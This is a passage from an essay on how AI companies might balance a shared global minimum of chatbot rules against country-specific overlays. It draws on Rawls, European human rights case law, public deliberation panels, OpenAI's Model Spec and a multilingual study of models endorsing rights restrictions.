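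Most people can accept this arrangement as long as the rules in the minimum are left unspecified. A long list of rules leaves countries little to decide, which brings back the objections to one rule everywhere, while a very short list gives minorities little protection from their compatriots, which was one of the problems with overlays. Philosophers and judges worked on where to draw this line long before chatbots existed.

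### Agreement without shared reasons

The philosopher John Rawls asked how people with different religions and philosophies could willingly live under the same basic laws. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which everyone supports the same laws, each for reasons from their own outlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives the example of the Second Vatican Council, which declared a right to religious freedom in 1965 and based it on human dignity as scripture and reason reveal it. An atheist can defend the same right without accepting any scripture.

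Rawls thought an agreement was more stable when each side valued its rules than when each side kept to them only because it lacked the power to impose its own. Suppose a company won't let its chatbot help track dissidents, and a government accepts this because it wants the chatbot. If the company later comes to depend on that country for a tenth of its revenue, the government can ask again. A rule that the country's own people value is harder to bargain away, at least if they are free to complain.

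An overlapping consensus also depends less on people's reasons than exporting a verdict does, because the same reasons needn't apply in both countries. If Germans opposed secret data collection because they remembered the secret police, and Brazilians opposed it because they feared fraud, both could support the same item in a shared minimum.

Rawls developed this idea for a single liberal society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he asked what liberal societies should tolerate in others, and answered with an imaginary country called Kazanistan. Islam is its favoured religion and only Muslims can hold high office, but other believers worship without fear and the government consults every group. Rawls called such a society "decent" and thought liberal countries should treat it as an equal. He thought they should not tolerate violations of a short list of rights, which includes subsistence, security,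 personal property, equality before the law, freedom from slavery, protection from genocide and some liberty of conscience, but not the right to vote. The philosopher Herr connects the two ideas by arguing that protecting human rights can fit into every acceptable worldview.

A company that followed Rawls could give Kazanistan an overlay that put the Islamic view first when users asked about marriage, but not one that helped officials persecute Christians. It is unclear whether the chatbot would have to answer a Muslim there who asked how to leave Islam, because "some liberty of conscience" is too vague a standard.

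Rawls also had a reason for keeping the list short that applies only weakly to companies. A society that violates a right on the list may face sanctions or even military attack, so every right on it is a possible ground for war. A company that declines to build an overlay isn't attacking anyone, so its list can be longer. But Rawls also thought that liberal governments should not press decent societies to become more liberal, because this shows too little respect and breeds resentment. A company whose chatbot half a country uses could cause the same resentment. Rawls's list is therefore a reasonable starting point for a shared minimum, but it doesn't settle how much a company should add.

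### Leaving morals to national authorities

For decades, human rights judges in Strasbourg have had to apply one set of rights to many countries. In 1971 an English court convicted the publisher Richard Handyside over *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish book for schoolchildren with a section on sex. Versions of it circulated freely in much of Europe. Handyside complained that the conviction violated his right to free expression, and the European Court of Human Rights (1976) ruled against him.

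The court accepted that free expression protects ideas that offend and shock. But it found no "uniform European conception of morals", according to the extract in the case summary *Freedom of Expression is Fundamental to Society*. It thought that national authorities, in daily contact with their own societies, could usually judge better than an international court what morals required. It therefore left states some discretion, which lawyers call the margin of appreciation, but it still reviews how they use it.

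If most European states protect something, the court tends to hold the others to the same standard. If they differ, it may give the state a wide margin, as the Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Minority Rights between the European Consensus* explains, although special national circumstances can outweigh even a clear consensus. A company could copy this by fixing a rule where most national panels agree and allowing variation where they don't.

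Leaving a margin to the state often means leaving it to the majority. In 1994 the court upheld Austria's seizure of a satirical film about God, Jesus and Mary that a cinema in Innsbruck had planned to show, noting that most people in the Tyrol were Catholic. By that reasoning, the more one religion dominates a region, the less freedom its critics have there. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued in 1999 that judges should not defer to national institutions at all in conflicts between majorities and minorities, since a minority that keeps losing at home has nobody else to turn to.

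Tripkovic (2021) defends the court in *A New Philosophy for the Margin of Appreciation and European Consensus*, arguing that human rights ultimately depend on what societies do and on a variety of values. On this view, a court that looks at national practice isn't abandoning rights. Even if that is true, a Tyrolean satirist belongs to Tyrolean society as much as a bishop does, so someone has to decide whose practice counts.

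The objection is stronger against an AI company than against the court. Handyside lost, but he could take the British government before judges it had not appointed alone. A user who thinks her country's overlay treats her people unfairly usually has nobody to complain to except the company that built it. A company that adopts the margin of appreciation therefore also needs an independent reviewer who can strike down an overlay when a minority complains.

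### What the four panels asked for

The 2023 forum came close to asking people directly about a shared minimum, in a group of proposals about which perspectives chatbots should draw on. The table shows support for these proposals after the discussions, using figures from Chang and colleagues.

| Chatbots should use perspectives from | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
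| The user's national organisations, unless these conflict with human rights or marginalise groups | 61.3% | 70.4% | 68.1% | 62.4% |
| The user's national organisations, whatever their record on human rights | 43.7% | 30.0% | 34.4% | 38.7% |
| International organisations, even against local or national perspectives | 62.4% | 62.7% | 55.1% | 54.8% |
| The country in which the chatbot was created | 77.4% | 51.4% | 47.9% | 57.7% |
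| Local media and national organisations, even against the chatbot maker's values | 62.3% | 71.2% | 75.2% | 64.0% |

The first two rows together describe local variation above a minimum, and all four panels wanted it. The weekend's discussions helped produce this result. Beforehand, Brazilians supported national organisations almost equally with and without the human rights condition, at 53.4% and 53.5%. Afterwards, the version with the condition was almost 18 points ahead. The German gap also grew, from 29 points to 40.

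The other rows make the answer much harder to use. At least a third of the Germans supported both national organisations that respect human rights and international organisations even where these contradict national ones. Suppose Germany's medical association and the World Health Organization disagree about how much alcohol is safe. Neither view violates anybody's rights, and those Germans have told the chatbot to follow both. Chang and colleagues conclude that participants cared more about whether an organisation respected rights and marginalised groups than about whether it was local, national or international. That seems right about the first two rows, but it doesn't help a chatbot choose between two respectable bodies.

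Brazilians' favourite source was the country that created the chatbot, which for most leading chatbots is the United States. Yet 62.3% of them also wanted chatbots to cite local sources that contradict the maker's values, so at least 39% must have supported both.

The proposals also did not define human rights or specify who would decide when an organisation has violated them. A participant thinking of torture could give the same answer as one thinking of abortion, and two participants thinking of abortion could have meant opposite things. The four panels' answers therefore show support for having a minimum but almost nothing about what it should contain.

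### Who sets the minimum

A transnational panel has a strong claim to set the minimum, because the minimum affects people everywhere. But agreement among ordinary people is a poor way to choose its contents, because people most need a minimum where a majority might vote against them, and high support is least likely there. Suppose the minimum included every proposal that won at least 70% support in each of the four countries in 2023. Limiting chatbots to friendly companionship would qualify, with at least 72.8% in each country, but the human rights condition would not, because it won only 61.3% in Brazil. Countries would then have to ban romantic chatbots but could allow chatbots that repeat the views of organisations that persecute minorities.

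Human rights law avoids this problem because its list of rights predates chatbots. When the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, no state voted against it, though eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia. The law applies mainly to states. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights cover companies, but the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* describes them as voluntary. (Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its content decisions.) Meta adopted a human rights policy based on these principles in 2021, so it has little reason to object if others judge its overlays by them.

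Governments are less united now than the 1948 vote suggests. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares what states said at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. The statements of Türkiye, Japan, and the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights. Not mentioning human rights isn't the same as rejecting them, and Uruguay itself belongs to the Group of 77. But a company may wait a long time for governments to agree on how human rights apply to chatbots.

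In the meantime, developers set the minimum themselves. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* does so with two levels of what it calls red-line principles. In every deployment, OpenAI won't let its models facilitate severe harms such as terrorism, child abuse, persecution and mass surveillance, or let anyone use them for manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. It also commits to safeguarding users' privacy. For its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, OpenAI adds that people should have easy access to reliable safety information, that they should know the important rules behind a model's behaviour, and that localisation should not override most of the Model Spec.

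OpenAI encourages other developers to follow the additional principles but doesn't require them to. A ministry that built its own chatbot on an OpenAI model would therefore have to respect the ban on persecution, but it could adapt the chatbot without telling users what it had changed.

Even in ChatGPT, localisation may override the rules that OpenAI classes as "guidelines", its weakest type. One of these is that no topic is off limits. The red lines alone therefore don't prevent a localised version from treating a topic as off limits, although stronger rules against lying and withholding important facts would make this harder.

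OpenAI's list is public and specific, and OpenAI can apply it without asking any government, but its own employees write and approve it. OpenAI reports that these employees often reach real consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely. They all chose to work for the same company, though, so their consensus doesn't show that a Saudi teacher or a Brazilian pastor would find reasons to agree.

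The best arrangement would probably start with the list of rights in human rights law. A transnational panel with reserved places for minorities would work out what each right requires of a chatbot, and the developer would have to carry out its decisions. The panel could add rules more easily than it could remove them. It would still have to settle hard questions of interpretation, but it would do so in public and without the company's commercial interests.

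### Whether models keep to a written minimum

A rule against overriding human rights is of little use if a model applies it in one language but not in another. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, tested this with invented cases in which a government restricts a right for some other benefit. For each of 24 articles of the Universal Declaration, they wrote a mild and a severe restriction, and set each one in normal times, during civil unrest and after a natural disaster. They translated the resulting 144 cases into seven languages besides English, for 1,152 in all.

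Eleven models wrote replies, and another model graded each reply from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). Models accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. GPT-3.5 was the most extreme case, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Models also accepted severe restrictions more readily after a disaster than during unrest, and they accepted limits on economic and social rights, such as education, more readily than limits on civil and political rights.

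A high score isn't always a mistake, because human rights law allows some limits on freedom of movement, such as closing roads after an earthquake. Approving a restriction in Hindi but rejecting the same one in Spanish is hard to defend. Some of the difference may come from machine translation, although translating the cases back into English mostly preserved their meaning, with Zulu the least reliable.

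Even the shortest list of rights, Rawls's, includes subsistence. A model that favours civil and political rights and gives up economic rights first would therefore weaken the minimum for people who worry more about food and schooling than about elections. Many of them live in countries that had no part in writing the developer's rules.

Instructions changed the models' scores more than language did. Samway and colleagues told each model to be a staunch defender either of individual rights or of government authority. In English, this changed the average score by 3.10 points on a scale that spans four points. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, rejected most restrictions by default, with an average of 2.27, but accepted nearly all of them when told to defend government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction.

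If a company adds country overlays through instructions, one that asks a model to respect national unity might unintentionally push it in the same direction as the blunter "defend government authority". Claude's result suggests that training can prevent this. The company needs to test the shared minimum again with each overlay switched on, in the languages people use in that country.

The study has several limits, but none of them explains the gap of almost two points between Spanish and Hindi. The models it tested date from 2025 or earlier and have been replaced by stronger ones. Two human graders gave the same score only 56% of the time, although they were within one point of each other in 95% of cases. When four people rated 20 of the cases, the written replies of nine of the eleven models differed significantly from their ratings, mostly by accepting more restrictions, but four people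 are too few to represent humanity.

### When a government speaks for local values

Governments already ask technology companies to restrict what people see, and such requests are increasing, according to Meta's *Human rights report* for 2025. Meta published case studies of requests to restrict political speech in 17 countries. These countries include Germany and New Zealand as well as Türkiye and Vietnam, so democracies make such requests too. Some of the requests may well have been justified.

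Removing a post leaves a visible gap, but with a chatbot, a government can instead ask the company for an overlay that reflects national values. Suppose a ministry asks that the chatbot respect national unity, which in practice means never mentioning that a minority once had its own schools. The ministry may say, correctly, that most citizens agree. But if it has kept the subject out of textbooks and newspapers for 30 years, it helped produce that agreement.

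Before accepting such a claim, a company can check whether the country's newspapers and libraries follow the same rule, whether citizens can argue against it in public without losing their jobs or their liberty, and whether anyone has consulted the minority. If the answers are no, the rule reflects the government's wishes, even if the ministry describes it differently.

If OpenAI refuses the overlay, the government can pass a law requiring the same thing. OpenAI's limits on localisation make an exception for legal compliance, so a government that controls its parliament can easily get round them, though ChatGPT must still tell users that something is missing. The red lines for every deployment contain no such exception, so a law requiring ChatGPT to hide opposition candidates would bring OpenAI's respect for local law into conflict with its promise to protect civic participation.

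### What the Saudi and Turkish panels can support

Asking the public directly works as a check on a ministry's claim only if people can speak freely. Meta's 2024 forum included panels in Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, where people have gone to prison over social media posts.

The Oversight Board considered a similar problem in March 2026. Meta had asked which countries it should leave out when it expands Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts. The board advised leaving out countries with repressive records until Meta could show that it protects contributors, because a government might punish people it identified as note writers. It also warned that the system could favour dominant ethnic, political or language groups. In its *Community Notes PAO*, Meta commits to carrying out only part of the board's first recommendation.

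Unlike Community Notes, panels have organisers who choose whom to invite, so a government can't easily flood a panel with loyal volunteers. But members talk to strangers over video, and someone who fears the police can't know who is listening.

How much fear of punishment could distort the panels' answers depends on the subject. Saudi and Turkish officials are unlikely to punish anyone for wanting users to choose what an AI agent remembers, so the panels can reasonably inform a rule about memory settings. They would be much weaker evidence on whether chatbots should criticise the king or the president. A majority for caution could mean that people want chatbots to be cautious or that they were afraid to say otherwise. A majority for open criticism would be more informative, because people would have taken a risk by expressing that view.

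Researchers have a way of asking dangerous questions more safely. They give half the participants a list of, say, four harmless statements, and the other half the same list with a sensitive one added, such as "chatbots should be free to criticise the government". People report only how many statements they agree with, never which ones. The estimated share who agree with the sensitive statement is

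$$\hat p=\bar y_{\text{long}}-\bar y_{\text{short}}$$

where each $\bar y$ is the average number for one list. If the averages are 2.5 and 2.1, about 40% agree with it. The price is precision. The 2024 panels averaged about 177 people, and if answers typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error for a panel of that size is 29 points. With 2,000 people it would still be about nine.

The method protects people's survey answers but not what they say in a group. If nobody dares to argue for open criticism during the weekend, the members never hear the case for it, and the final survey measures private opinion rather than a deliberated verdict. A company cannot yet learn what informed Saudis would want on such subjects. It should treat Saudi Arabia as a country without a verdict and keep the global default, rather than take silence as consent to an overlay.

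### Four questions for drawing the line

A company that has to decide whether a behaviour belongs in the shared minimum, in a country overlay or in a user's settings could ask these questions in order:

1. Does the behaviour help people to harm others across borders? If so, and if the countries concerned recognise it as harm, it belongs in the shared minimum.
2. Is a basic right at stake? If so, the minimum has to protect the right, and countries may vary only what is left.
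3. Does disagreement between countries survive deliberation? If it does, defaults can differ by country. If it doesn't, one global default will do.
4. Can each user choose for herself without affecting others? If she can, the default is only a starting point. If she can't, a national rule needs much stronger support.

The order matters because it keeps a popular overlay from affecting a right. It also makes the result depend mostly on the second question, which is the hardest to answer.

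| Case | Harm across borders | Basic right | Disagreement survives | User can choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation from online activity | Rarely | Privacy | Yes | Yes |
| Romantic companionship | No | Not clearly | Hardly | Yes |
| A question about blasphemy | Rarely | Expression and belief | Not known | Partly |
| A state's request to omit facts about a minority | Sometimes | Information and equality | Doesn't matter | No |

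Personalisation is the easiest case, but the answer still depends on what privacy requires. If it requires only that users know about the practice and can stop it, personalisation could be on by default in Brazil and off by default in Germany. If it requires permission beforehand, personalisation must be off everywhere until the user agrees, and countries could differ only over details such as how long a company keeps the data. Requiring permission seems better. Majorities on all four panels supported personalisation with permission, and people who want the feature would have to do little more than tap a screen.

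The last two questions suggest different policies on romantic companionship. The four panels agreed almost exactly that chatbots should offer friendship and not romance, which supports one global default. But an adult who wants a romantic chatbot affects few people besides herself, and that is a reason to let her decide.

At least 9% of American and nearly 16% of Brazilian participants must have supported both limiting chatbots to friendship and letting informed users do as they like, including romance. Some of them may have understood the limit as a default that an informed user could lift. A chatbot that keeps to friendship unless an adult asks for something else would suit them, and the Model Spec's instruction that models not start flirting already goes some way towards this. But most participants didn't support giving informed users that freedom, and the four questions can't settle whether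 a majority's dislike of what other adults do in private should count. Someone who thinks it should will want a ban, which a follower of John Stuart Mill would reject.

Suppose a student in Lahore asks what a novel banned in Pakistan says about the Prophet. Basic rights seem to support both answering and refusing. In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights treated respect for believers' feelings as part of religious freedom and gave Austria wide discretion. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, concluded that blasphemy laws are generally incompatible with that treaty. A company that promises to follow human rights law has to choose between these positions.

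The 2023 panels would not help the student much either. The share of participants who wanted an assistant chatbot to be able to reply in ways, or on topics, that some people might find offensive ranged from only 33.3% in Germany to 40.7% in Spain. Taken literally, that wording covers a sober summary of the novel as well as a crude joke, but the participants were probably thinking of the joke.

Separating the two answers most of the question. The shared minimum should guarantee a neutral account of what the novel contains and why it angered people, along with a warning about the law, because without this the student can't form her own view. Countries could differ on whether the chatbot should also write new satire in the same spirit. The four questions don't settle whether it should quote the most offensive passage, because a quotation is a fact about the book but could also put her in danger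 of a death sentence in Pakistan.

In the last case, a government asks a company to leave out the fact that the country's army expelled a minority from a province a generation ago. Under the second question, the company should not build the overlay, even if a national panel approved the omission by nine to one, since the people with most to lose might be the one in ten who objected. Users can't choose for themselves either, because they can't ask for a fact they have never heard of. The Model Spec treats a real event similarly. Its example of a good answer about Tiananmen Square describes the 1989 massacre and adds that China censors discussion of it.

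The four questions no longer help once the government makes the omission compulsory. If the company obeys and tells users that something is missing, they at least know to look elsewhere. If the law forbids the notice as well, the company can decline to discuss the province. That avoids spreading the official account, but OpenAI's view is that refusing to discuss a polarising subject quietly supports the status quo. The company can instead leave the country, but members of the minority would then lose a tool that they may also use to read a hospital letter in the majority's language. The company should rule out only one option in advance, which is having the chatbot state that the expulsion never happened. To choose among the others, it will have to judge how many people each would hurt, and it should ask members of the minority, including those who have fled abroad and can answer freely.
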